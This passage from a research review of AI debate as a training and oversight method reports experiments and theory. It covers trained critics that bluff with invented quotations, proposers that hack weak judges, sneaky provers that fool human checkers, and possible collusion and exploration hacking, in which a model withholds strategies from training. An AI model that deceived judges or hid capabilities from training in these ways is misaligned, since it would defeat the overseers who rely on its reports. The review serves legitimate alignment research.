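To test debate with a weaker judge, the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words, which left it little chance of solving the problems by itself. The judge's MCC fell fastest with no critic, more slowly with a critic, and most slowly when the proposer could also write a rebuttal. Validation accuracy followed the same order.

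With the rebuttal, the proposer's accuracy nearly matched its accuracy in ordinary debate under the full-strength judge. The MCC was lower throughout but declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start, although a worse judge also slows learning. In preliminary runs, the rebuttal had no advantage under the full-strength judge, where ordinary debate already kept the judge reliable.

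The debates themselves were less encouraging. The critic mainly bluffed, often by making up quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and the weak judge was easily swayed. In its rebuttal, the proposer used capital letters and made accusations of its own. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read.

Some of this bluffing looks preventable. In the reading experiments, a program checked every quotation against the story, and a similar program could check a critic's quotations against the solution. This would take almost no compute and would not limit the critic's arguments. But it would not catch false claims about the mathematics, and a critic that could no longer invent quotations might rely more on such claims.

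### Players prompted to mislead

In another set of experiments, the players were prompted to mislead. The proposer had to give a wrong final answer and hide the error. The critic had to argue for the false verdict, defending wrong solutions and attacking correct ones.

The proposer at first followed its instruction to give wrong answers, so its accuracy started much lower than that of a proposer with an ordinary prompt. It did not always hide the instruction well, and in one early solution it wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. After training, its peak accuracy was similar to that of the proposer with an ordinary prompt, with or without a critic. Late in the run, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems. The critic still helped keep the judge reliable.

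Under the weakened judge, the researchers also prompted both players to mislead at once. The critic invented errors throughout training and the judge often accepted them, so the MCC was lower than with ordinary prompts, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same. In the Qwen runs, the proposer also kept learning from a judge that the critic had misled.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. Their experiment shows that the reward can override an instruction that conflicts with it. They acknowledge that it is a mild test of misalignment, because the model had no goal of its own to protect. A model with a lasting preference for a particular wrong answer might resist training.

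Two misaligned players could also collude. Kenton and colleagues point out that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players are trying to win. They therefore intend debate for models not yet misaligned enough to collude, with training that gives each player a reason not to start colluding.

### Critics trained on the true answers

The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early, which could mean the model was unable to find more errors. To test this, the researchers used the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash as a fixed proposer and trained only the critic, this time with true answers.

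In one version, the critic earned a reward for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong. It learned to do this with reasonable accuracy on new problems, so it could recognise many of the errors. In the other version, it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict, endorsing correct solutions and refuting wrong ones, and its reward rose only slowly.

The main obstacle was therefore convincing the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or too hard to change. Elasky and colleagues had found that debate helped only when the critic classified solutions better than the judge did alone. This experiment suggests that a critic that can classify solutions may still struggle to convince the judge. That difficulty could also help explain why debate levelled off about 2.6 percentage points below RLVR, though Kenton and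 colleagues say they do not know the cause.

The judge's instructions may have made the task harder. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer. So even after the critic has exposed a real mistake, the judge may need to solve the problem itself. In the prime-counting game, by contrast, a player loses as soon as the judge finds one of its claims false. Having the judge assess the reasoning as well would bring the experiment closer to the theory, but the researchers would then need reference solutions instead of reference answers.

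### Alternatives to a trained critic

The researchers also tried two ways to reduce reward hacking without a critic. In the first, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem and gave a reward of 1 to the one it judged better and 0 to the other. The proposer hacked the judge faster than in the ordinary runs without a critic, even though a correct solution might have helped the judge spot a wrong one. This happened because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. The same problem could also affect debate designs in which both players propose answers and the judge picks one.

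In the second, the proposer had to write its solution as short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than with ordinary solutions. The researchers think the format may have diverted some of the model's effort from the mathematics.

In preliminary runs, debate did no better than training without a critic when it could end in a draw or when the critic's weights were fixed. Kenton and colleagues conclude that training the critic together with the proposer is essential, a stronger claim than the best-of-N experiments would suggest. But they give no accuracy figures for the preliminary runs. The fixed critics also came from a model API, so they may have differed from the trained critic in ability as well as in having fixed weights.

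### Why this critic did less damage than the Qwen one

The Qwen and DeepMind setups differed in several ways:

| | Qwen study | DeepMind study |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, eight verdicts |
| Problems | Already largely mastered | Just under two-thirds solved at the start |
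| Limit on a critique | 768 tokens | 50 to 150 words |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. Harder problems leave the proposer more to learn and let the critic win honestly more often. At the peak accuracy of 74.7% under debate training, an honest critic with a perfect judge would still win about 25 debates in 100, compared with perhaps five or ten on a nearly mastered dataset.

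They also point to their more capable models and to full-parameter training, which updates all of a model's weights instead of a small added set. A better judge probably helped, since the Qwen judge deteriorated more slowly than the Llama judge, and the weakened Gemini judge was much less robust than the ordinary one. Why full-parameter training would protect a judge is less clear, because it gives the critic at least as much freedom to learn tricks.

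None of these differences was enough by itself. In the preliminary DeepMind runs without word limits, the critic dominated the game despite the harder problems and more capable models. The word limit therefore has the most direct evidence. A limit of 768 tokens allows about 550 words of ordinary English, and the critic spoke twice in the four-turn Qwen debates. Repeating the Qwen experiment with 150-word critiques would show how much of the contrast comes from length. However, harsh language can be brief, and a weak judge such as Llama might still be swayed by it.

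### Judge ability and the gap between judge and policy

Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy" (the model being trained). The cause could be the gap in ability between the two, or just that weak judges are easy to fool. Their test with a weakened judge does not distinguish between these explanations, because weakening the judge also widened the gap.

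In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate them by pairing different policies with different judges. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on grade-school mathematics without a critic. Most judges were at least as large as the policy, and all answered "yes" or "no" without reasoning first. Wang measured each judge's initial skill by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one.

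Two pairings show the idea:

| Policy and judge | Judge's size relative to policy | Judge's AUC | Steps until half fooled | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B policy, 3B judge | 6.3 times | 0.844 | 26 | 82% |
| 1.5B policy, 7B judge | 4.9 times | 0.873 | 90 | 41% |

The last two columns use the "fooled fraction", which is the rise in the judge's acceptance of wrong answers as a share of the largest possible rise. The first judge was fooled about 3.5 times sooner than the second, although it had the larger advantage over its policy. If the size of that advantage determined how soon a judge was fooled, the first judge should have lasted at least as long as the second. A second planned comparison gave the same result.

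Across all 12 pairings, judges with a higher AUC were fooled less deeply (rank correlation −0.69). Within each model family, the larger judge did better. But size did not predict performance well across families, since three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with fooled fractions of 37%, 67% and 85%. Wang notes that 12 pairings are too few to separate the judge's ability from the gap statistically.

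The study also provides little evidence about judges weaker than the policy, which was the situation at DeepMind. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved almost as many problems (58.5% compared with 61%). It also came from a different model family. Wang found no sign that the gap mattered in that pairing, but both this judge and the larger one used for comparison ended up almost completely fooled, so there was little room for a difference.

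Hacking took a different form in these small models. They wrote fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes, such as adding 5, 8 and 28 and getting 31, rather than learning to imitate the judge. Even the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted these solutions. Training on the judges' verdicts produced no detectable gain in accuracy on new problems when the models gave their most likely answers, while training on true answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points. DeepMind's proposer, however, improved for a while without a critic, so a judge can be useful before it fails.

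Kenton and colleagues envisage each generation of models judging the training of the next. If a judge's own ability matters most, this process should become safer as judges improve, even if each new model stays equally far ahead of its judge. If the gap between model and judge matters most, better judges would not make the process safer while the gap stays the same, and debate would have to make up for the same disadvantage in every generation. Testing which matters more would require several judges and several stronger policies, with a trained critic in some of the runs.

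## What the theory assumes about training, and trained players in related games

DeepMind's cross-play tests suggested that both players had stopped improving against nearby versions of each other. The theoretical case for debate requires more than that, because it concerns play at equilibrium and doesn't establish that training reaches it.

### An argument about the end of training

Irving and colleagues hoped that every Nash equilibrium is honest and, separately, that training reaches one. The second hope requires some form of gradient descent to find an approximate equilibrium and training to stay stable around it. They noted that players might instead learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to an opponent that happens to try it. The trained model could then be dishonest even if every equilibrium is honest.

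Later theory has mostly studied the equilibria, not how training might reach them. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) rates a debate design by how few errors remain when both debaters play optimally. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) shows that, under suitable rules and with limited computing time, the player arguing for the correct answer can always expect the larger payoff. It presents this as a justification for self-play training, but the proof shows only that a winning strategy exists, not that a model will find it.

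Prompted debaters are usually far from equilibrium. Any gain from best-of-N selection shows this, and Claude 2 gained from it even after training. A debater that doesn't gain may still be far from equilibrium, because a winning strategy may be too rare to appear in the samples.

Best-of-N debaters aren't at equilibrium either, because neither debater has adapted to the other's tactics. A debate between them therefore can't refute the theory if the liar wins or confirm it if the honest player wins, since the loser may have missed a better argument.

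### Learning from an unfamiliar judge

Most of this theory also assumes that the players know how the judge will decide. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its debaters know only a set of possible judges. They have to learn which judge they face, and so which answers are correct, one verdict at a time.

One of their examples shows how a proposer can settle on a wrong answer. The same yes-or-no question comes up in every round, and the proposer chooses an answer and one of two arguments. If it uses the decisive argument, the judge gives the true answer whatever the critic says. If it uses the other argument, the judge adopts whatever answer the critic gives. The proposer starts with a random answer and argument and changes them only after a loss.

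A quarter of the time, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the indecisive argument. If the critic always agrees with the proposer, the judge accepts the wrong answer, so the proposer never loses and repeats the mistake forever. If the critic always disagrees, the proposer drops each losing combination and finds the right one after 1.5 losses on average.

The agreeable critic is optimal under a common mathematical objective that judges a critic by its losses against the worst possible opponent. Any critic loses every round to a proposer with perfect arguments, so none can do better than the agreeable one. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose counting only the losses that the critic could have avoided. Ordinary reinforcement learning would also reward this critic for disagreeing, but only if it tried disagreeing often enough to discover the reward.

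In another constructed example, competing debaters that follow the new objective can still be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters that cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that researchers try training cooperative debaters. These worst-case results about small artificial problems show that competition can prevent learning, but not how often it would do so with language models.

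### What a safety case would need from training

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what debate training would have to achieve. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre that the company resets regularly.

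The argument is that debate training keeps the agent's error rate low, and that a few errors cannot cause a disaster in this setting. An agent that makes errors in 1% of 1,000 actions makes about ten errors, so the developer has to show that serious sabotage would take many more than ten. Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques. The argument requires four things of training, and different kinds of experiment are relevant to each.

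The first assumption is that training converges near a global equilibrium, where no alternative policy would do much better, rather than a local one, where small changes don't help but larger ones might. Prompted and best-of-N debaters provide almost no evidence about this because their weights never change. In a training run, rewards that level off and cross-play can show that the players have stopped improving locally. A harder test would freeze one player and train a new opponent against it from a different starting point. If the new opponent won easily, the original players had not reached a global equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues list several open empirical questions, including whether training reliably reaches equilibrium.

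Training must also explore widely enough. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. A debater might never use a good counterargument, for example, to keep people from seeing it. Best-of-N sampling could help, since Buhl and colleagues suggest sampling from a trusted model to estimate how much reward further exploration should bring, then comparing this with what the trained model found. The sampled model must be trusted because a model that avoids a strategy in training could also leave it out of its samples.

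The third requirement is that people judge the final claims without large systematic errors, and that any model standing in for them reproduces their judgments accurately. Prompted debates on questions with known answers can reveal ordinary mistakes, and best-of-N debates can reveal errors that mild optimisation exploits. Only trained debaters can show which errors debaters would find over a long training run, such as the judge's preference for harsh language in the Qwen runs.

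Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training, which fits the experiments by Rad and colleagues with corrupted rewards. Lechner and colleagues prove that random errors don't always average out. If a problem normally forces d mistakes and k of the judge's verdicts are corrupted, every learner may make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k, even when the debaters cooperate. In standard online learning, where the learner sees true labels except for the corrupted ones, the error rate eventually approaches the corruption rate. The proof concerns specially constructed problems, so it is a reason to measure the effect of random errors in each setting, not to assume they will be disastrous.

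Finally, training has to continue during deployment. The developer keeps running debates on the agent's answers and actions and regularly retrains the model on the results, so that its behaviour doesn't drift as its tasks change. Testing this would require a long run in which the questions change after the initial training, and a judge that stays reliable indefinitely. None of the debate studies described so far included such a run. DeepMind's plan to deploy only the proposer's first response would hide the critic from users, but under this safety case the developer would still need the critic to keep running debates.

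### Prover–estimator debate

Buhl and colleagues based their sketch on prover–estimator debate, a set of rules that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The rules address a weakness in debates that break a claim into smaller claims.

An obfuscated argument has a flaw that neither debater can locate. Suppose a number is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. A dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Both players know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither can tell which, so the honest player can't point to the flaw and loses.

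In prover–estimator debate, the prover breaks the claim into subclaims and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low, and says which. The prover gains more for correctly identifying a larger error, and the estimator loses the same amount. The debate continues on that subclaim until a human can judge directly. Suppose there are ten subclaims, each stating that a different range contains no factor of a number. If only one range contains a factor and neither player knows which, the estimator can give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false, and the prover gains very little from challenging any of them.

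The guarantee concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, here the prover, commits to a strategy and the other then chooses its best response. If the prover can answer its own subclaims, and small errors in those answers rarely change the conclusion (a condition called stability), its answers at equilibrium are almost always correct. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in an earlier preprint's definition of stability.

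Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether training has succeeded by looking at the prover's average payoff. That may take many debates. The payoff they guarantee to an honest prover is only

1/ρ^(d+1)

where ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims and d is the depth of the debate. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is 1/256, or about 0.004. If the payoff from a single debate had a standard deviation of 0.5, it would take about 16,000 debates to reduce the standard error of the average to 0.004. Actual payoffs could be larger, but the guarantee doesn't promise a strong training signal.

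### Guan and Hou's training runs

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play this game on QuALITY. Each debate started with the claim that a particular option was the correct answer to a question about a story. The prover and estimator began as separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 1-billion-parameter model. An oracle made up of stronger commercial models replaced the human judge and decided by majority vote whether subclaims were true.

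Training lasted up to 100 iterations. In each one, the estimator learned from the oracle's labels to give more accurate probabilities. The prover received a reinforcement learning update, with a KL penalty, only every fifth iteration, so it had at most 20.

Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the error in its probabilities fluctuated throughout. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the original model stayed almost flat. Larger models with 3 and 8 billion parameters didn't do noticeably better. The 8-billion-parameter run used 200 GB of GPU memory and took four days for 120 iterations.

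A transcript from the trained 3-billion-parameter model shows that neither player could yet perform its role, a more basic problem. The prover's first subclaim didn't represent the original claim, and its second had little to do with the first. The estimator could read the story but still gave probabilities near 50% at every level. The incentives in the rules therefore had little useful behaviour to act on.

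### Is the mismatch structural?

Guan and Hou conclude that the players converged either to "degenerate strategies that exploit estimator weaknesses" or to uninformative equilibria. They attribute this to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training, not to insufficient scale.

Their results don't support such a strong conclusion. A prover whose KL divergence stays flat has hardly changed, so it can't have converged to a new strategy, dishonest or otherwise. Guan and Hou themselves say that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same.

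Their limitations section also lists several causes that have little to do with the rules of the game: the models were small, the debates were shallow, the oracle's verdicts were noisy, and nothing in the training directly rewarded coherent subclaims. Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscated arguments, which had little chance to arise in such shallow debates. They describe two baselines, a model that answers directly and a conventional debate, but report no results for either, so it is unclear whether prover–estimator debate was any harder to learn.

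The experiment also departed from the theoretical game. In the original rules, the estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and the human judges only the final subclaim. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator directly on the oracle's labels, which should have made its task easier, and rewarded the prover for reaching correct final answers. Even if both players had learned well, the experiment would only partly have tested the incentives the theorem describes.

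The 8-billion-parameter Llama debaters in the study by Arnesen and colleagues did learn to win on QuALITY after imitating existing speeches. Their game was simpler, since the debaters did not have to break claims into subclaims or estimate probabilities. But the result shows that models of this size can learn to debate on this dataset after enough preparation.

Guan and Hou are right that an equilibrium with good properties may be hard to reach by training, and Lechner and colleagues prove by example that games with this problem exist. We don't yet know whether prover–estimator debate is one of them. Guan and Hou's plan for future work would test this better. They propose making the oracle reliable, training the estimator on clean subclaims until its probabilities are accurate, and only then training the two players together. If the prover then changed substantially and still preferred misleading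 subclaims, the case for a structural problem would be much stronger.

### Rules that may be easier to train on

Another response is to change the equilibrium. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) designed rules for the same class of problems that make honesty a dominant strategy, meaning that it works best whatever the opponent does. Honesty is therefore a player's best strategy even before its opponent becomes competent. The guarantee also holds for each individual question, whereas prover–estimator debate guarantees only that a dishonest prover loses on average.

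Under these rules, Alice breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a subclaim to debate further. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, she must be wrongly counting at least one-sixth of the papers as support. If Bob picks a random paper from her two-thirds, he has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding one of these. If Alice instead says that only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake could overturn her argument, so Bob objects and wins.

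Li and colleagues write that dominant strategies are much more stable and tractable to train for than Stackelberg equilibria, but they report no training runs. Their rules also leave the reward sparse. If the debate has five levels and Bob has a 1/4 chance of choosing a false subclaim at each, he catches the lie in about one debate in 1,000. Repeating the debate makes detection reliable, but each reward then requires many debates. Li and colleagues prove that no rules that treat human judgment as a black box can do substantially better on these problems.

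### Provers and verifiers that train together

Three other studies trained players in games close to debate. Hammond and Adam-Day (2025), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, compared several sets of rules, including debate. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model at OpenAI to write solutions that a weaker model could check. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to remove a cost of that method. The verifier in these games corresponds to the judge, and all three studies trained it with known answers:

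| Study | Who argues | What the arguing model learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hammond and Adam-Day | One or two provers | Obtain a particular verdict from the verifier |
| Kirchner and colleagues | One model with a "helpful" and a "sneaky" role | Convince the verifier of a correct solution (helpful) or a wrong one (sneaky) |
| Kim and Lee | A translator with a "faithful" and a "sneaky" role | Make another model's answer convincing (faithful), or a wrong answer (sneaky) |

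Hammond and Adam-Day provide the most direct evidence about debate. Their GPT-4o provers argued about whether a program met its specification, and a GPT-4o-mini verifier decided. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug. Both models went through eight rounds of expert iteration (fine-tuning on selected transcripts from earlier rounds). Under every set of rules, the verifier was somewhat more accurate than a verifier trained alone. The largest gains, about 11%, came from rules in which the verifier questioned either one prover or two provers that shared a goal but couldn't communicate.

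Debate did less well partly because of how Hammond and Adam-Day selected the training transcripts. The verifier initially accepted too few programs and learned only from transcripts in which its verdict was correct, so its training data contained few acceptances and it became even more reluctant to accept. Hammond and Adam-Day then replaced some of its verdicts with the true answer during training. This reduced the share of programs the verifier got wrong in all ten attempts, and debate did particularly well.

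Hammond and Adam-Day also trained small networks to decide whether two graphs had the same structure. The verifier became almost perfect when it could question a single prover but didn't improve with debate. The verifier can solve this task easily by picking a point in one graph and asking the prover for the matching point in the other. Hammond and Adam-Day think this strategy was harder to learn with two provers, so the result reflects the task more than debate in general.

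Their study therefore shows that the way a judge learns can change how debate compares with other rules. It can't show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers, because the provers argued about programs that others had written. Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge that expert iteration also differs from the reinforcement learning in the original proposal.

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems. In each round, they trained a small verifier to recognise correct solutions, then used reinforcement learning to train the larger prover in both roles, helpful and sneaky. They checked solutions against known answers, so that a helpful solution earned a high reward only if it was correct, and a sneaky one only if it was wrong. Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool.

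The verifier reads one solution at a time and there is no exchange of arguments, so Kirchner and colleagues compare their setup to consultancy. Their results are evidence about training a judge against deception, not about whether an opponent can expose a lie. Like Radhakrishnan's runs at Anthropic, they support training the judge alongside the debaters when the correct answers are known.

People with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, even though the sneaky prover had trained only against a model. Tricks that a debater learns against a model judge may also work on people.

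Training for checkable solutions also made the prover less accurate than training for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee report that Kirchner and colleagues' prover was about 60% accurate when trained for checkable solutions, compared with 80% when trained only to be correct. In Kim and Lee's own version, which used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, accuracy was 22.3% with training for checkable solutions and 57.0% with training for correctness alone.

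Kim and Lee avoided nearly all of this loss by dividing the work. They first trained a solver to get the right answer, then a translator to rewrite its solution in a form a small verifier could check. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and the combined system scored 56.9%. When the solver was wrong, the faithful translator lost reward for being unusually convincing. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

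Neither player in their game answers an opponent, so the experiment doesn't test debate. But it suggests that debate training may also reduce accuracy, because a proposer has to find the right answer and persuade a weaker judge in the same response. Private reasoning before the visible answer, which the DeepMind players had, may limit this loss by letting the model solve the problem before it considers how to present the answer. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the lack of such reasoning may have caused part of the accuracy loss in the original game.

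## What changes when trained debaters replace sampled ones

Most of what researchers believe about debate comes from studies of prompted or best-of-N debaters. The table compares those studies with studies that trained their debaters. "Own answer" means the proposer defended its own answer to the question instead of one the experimenters chose.

| Study | Debaters | Sides | Task | Judge | Main measure | Result |
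|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues (2023) | People; prompted GPT-4 | Assigned | QuALITY, story hidden | People | Judge accuracy | Debate beat consultancy with human debaters, not with GPT-4 |
| Radhakrishnan (2023) | Claude 2, trained with PPO | Assigned | QuALITY, story hidden | Model, also trained | Judge accuracy | No strong effect of debater skill |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | Best-of-N, four models | Assigned | QuALITY, story hidden | Models; people | Judge accuracy | Rose with persuasiveness |
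| Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) | Gemini Pro 1.5, best of four | Mostly assigned | Nine tasks, text hidden in three | Four models | Judge accuracy | Debate helped mainly where the text was hidden |
| Arnesen and colleagues (2024) | 8B Llama, trained with DPO | Assigned | QuALITY, story hidden | Fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo | Judge accuracy | Rose by 4 points |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Prompted Claude Opus 4.5 | Assigned | Facts about science and technology | People; models | Judge accuracy | Rose for people, mixed for models |
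| Elasky and colleagues (2026) | Prompted, five pairings | Own answer | Code; grid puzzles | Weaker models | Judge macro-F1 | Rose in three pairings |
| Arcadia Alignment (2026) | Best-of-N for both players | Own answer | Code; grid puzzles; Lean proofs | Weaker models | Proposer accuracy | A critic helped, but optimising it made no clear difference |
| Qwen study (2026) | Qwen3-30B, trained with RL | Own answer | Mathematics, largely mastered | Llama 8B; the same Qwen | Proposer and judge accuracy | Proposer improved, judge got worse |
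| Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) | Gemini 2.5 Flash class, trained with RL | Own answer | Harder mathematics | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Proposer accuracy, judge MCC | Both held up longer than without a critic |
| Guan and Hou (2026) | Small Llamas, trained with RL | Claim about one option | QuALITY | Stronger models | Training metrics | Neither player clearly improved |

No two rows differ only in how the experimenters produced the debaters. In the two DeepMind studies, for example, debate did little for judges on text-only questions in 2024 but protected a judge during training in 2026. The 2026 study also had more capable debaters and judges, harder mathematics, a proposer that wrote its own answers, and a word limit for the critic. It tracked accuracy over a whole run instead of measuring it once. Because these things changed along with the training of the debaters, we can't attribute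 the better result to training alone.

The QuALITY studies by Khan and colleagues and by Arnesen and colleagues are the closest match. Both assigned the debaters sides, had them write simultaneously and used GPT-4-Turbo as a judge. But Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their judge and trained a much smaller debater, which first learned to imitate speeches from Khan and colleagues' study.

### Persuasive debaters and accurate judges

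Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues found the same after DPO training, which is fairly good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on selection. However, Radhakrishnan's PPO runs showed no strong effect, and in the Qwen runs the judge became less accurate as the critic learned to win. Arnesen and colleagues also considered Khan and colleagues' trend ambiguous among GPT-4-level debaters, the strongest in that study, which is a problem for anyone extending the trend to current models.

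When two copies of a model defend assigned answers, the judge's accuracy is the share of debates the correct side wins. It therefore depends on how much more persuasive the correct side is, not on how persuasive the two sides are overall. Suppose the correct side starts 200 Elo points ahead and so wins 76% of debates. If training adds 270 points to each side, the correct side still wins 76%. If training adds 290 points to the correct side and 250 to the wrong one, the lead grows to 240 points and accuracy rises to 80%.

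These invented figures resemble the changes that Arnesen and colleagues measured, a gain of about 270 Elo points and 4 points of accuracy. Most of what their debaters learned may therefore have helped both sides equally. The researchers make the related argument that if a trick is equally persuasive for true and false claims, rewarding it should not make the judge more accurate.

When debaters are assigned sides, a harsh tone does little harm because both can use it and the effects cancel out. In a proposer–critic game, only the critic attacks, so a harsh tone pushes every verdict towards rejection. The Qwen result may therefore be due as much to the game's rules as to training. But assigning sides doesn't guarantee protection, since Radhakrishnan's debater at first learned a stock opening that worked only for wrong answers.

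Decent evidence links persuasiveness to accuracy when evenly matched debaters defend assigned answers about a hidden text, but there is no good reason to expect the same link for a critic rewarded for getting solutions rejected.

### Debate when the judge can see everything

The 2024 DeepMind study found little benefit from debate on text-only questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, and early tests by Khan and colleagues suggested the same. If debate helps mainly by giving the judge hidden evidence, training with it on mathematics or programming should achieve little.

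This was too pessimistic even for prompted debaters. The judges that Elasky and colleagues tested saw the whole problem and the whole solution, and a critic still helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the rate of false acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while false rejections hardly changed. Reducing false acceptances is more useful because Rad and colleagues found that they do more damage in training than false rejections.

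Kenton, Janzer and colleagues go further and argue that the main benefit of debate emerges during training. An experiment that measures the judge once can't detect this benefit. Suppose a judge starts at 84% accuracy with or without a critic, and after a long training run its accuracy is 82% with a critic and 65% without one. A test before training would show no benefit from the critic, although by the end the judge would be 17 percentage points more accurate with it.

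The DeepMind result comes from one kind of task and one family of models, and the lower learning rate in the debate runs may explain some of the stability. It is still a strong reason not to dismiss debate training because of a single test with prompted models. The effect of a critic probably depends on whether the judge makes mistakes that the critic can correct. A judge makes such mistakes immediately when a text is hidden from it, and gradually starts to make them when a proposer is trained against it. This would also explain why a critic made no clear difference to proposer accuracy in the Qwen runs with the stronger judge, which made few mistakes at the start.

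### Whether a prompted critic is enough

Arcadia Alignment concluded that a prompted critic and a prompted rebuttal are sufficient on most questions, while Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. These conclusions rest on different comparisons. Arcadia found no clear difference in proposer accuracy between training with an optimised critic and with an ordinary one, whereas DeepMind found that a frozen critic was no better than no critic. The results still conflict on whether an untrained critic helps, because an ordinary critic stopped judge hacking on Arcadia's programming problems.

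The most likely explanation is the amount of optimisation. A frozen critic keeps making the same kinds of objection, so over a long training run the proposer can learn which errors it misses. The proposer can't learn this from best-of-10 selection.

*RLAC* (2025) provides direct evidence of such learning, in a game with no judge to persuade. A generator writes a biography or a program, and a critic names one fact it expects to be wrong or one test case it expects the program to fail. An external validator checks that point. The critic wins if the error is real, and the generator wins otherwise. The experimenters ran this game with both a trained critic and a frozen one.

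The generator soon survived about 81% of the frozen critic's challenges to its biographies, but only about 60% of the trained critic's challenges after 16 rounds. In programming, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%.

The effect on the generator's work was smaller. In its biographies, 82.5% of the facts were correct with the frozen critic and 81.7% with the trained one. The frozen critic's figure was higher partly because the generator wrote less, with 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, the generator scored 93.3% with the trained critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of two problems.

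Other differences may also help explain the conflict. Arcadia averaged over 50 critiques of each solution, and DeepMind's frozen critics may have been weak. Arcadia's main judge also answered in one word, whereas DeepMind's could reason at length and perhaps needed an ordinary critique less. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Arcadia's critic still helped when the judge could reason first.

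DeepMind provides the least evidence on this point, a single sentence about preliminary runs, although that evidence comes from real training. Arcadia documented its experiment much more fully, but used 28 questions and mild optimisation. It described its results on optimising the critic as inconclusive.

*RLAC* has the best documented comparison of frozen and trained critics, but its critic can't persuade the validator that a correct fact is wrong, which removes the main danger of training a critic. When the experimenters replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts ended at 60.7%, slightly below the untrained model's 61.9%. Training a critic against a persuadable judge falls somewhere between training it with a validator it can't persuade and training it with random verdicts.

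A prompted critic is probably enough early in a training run, but probably not for a long run. The claim about long runs depends heavily on *RLAC*, so it could easily be wrong for debates that can also be won with harsh language.

### How robust the judge is

Judges looked robust in the selection experiments by Khan and colleagues, but they were much easier to exploit in training, where long critiques and last-turn attacks worked well.

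Part of the difference is that Khan and colleagues discarded any argument longer than 150 words, which was also the highest limit DeepMind tested for its critics. This length limit therefore gave the judges in the selection study the same kind of protection that training later required.

Sampling can uncover a last-turn attack only if the rules allow it, which Arcadia's did not, and the untrained model already uses it occasionally.

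Average accuracy can also hide how much a judge depends on the critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports judge recall, the share of relevant cases the judge identifies, for three of the pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested. When Qwen3.5-35B judged the larger Qwen model, its recall was 87.5% if the critic was right and 46.6% if the critic was wrong. The other two judges' recall was 34 and 25 percentage points lower when the critic was wrong. Critics probably make more mistakes on hard problems, which would explain some of the gap.

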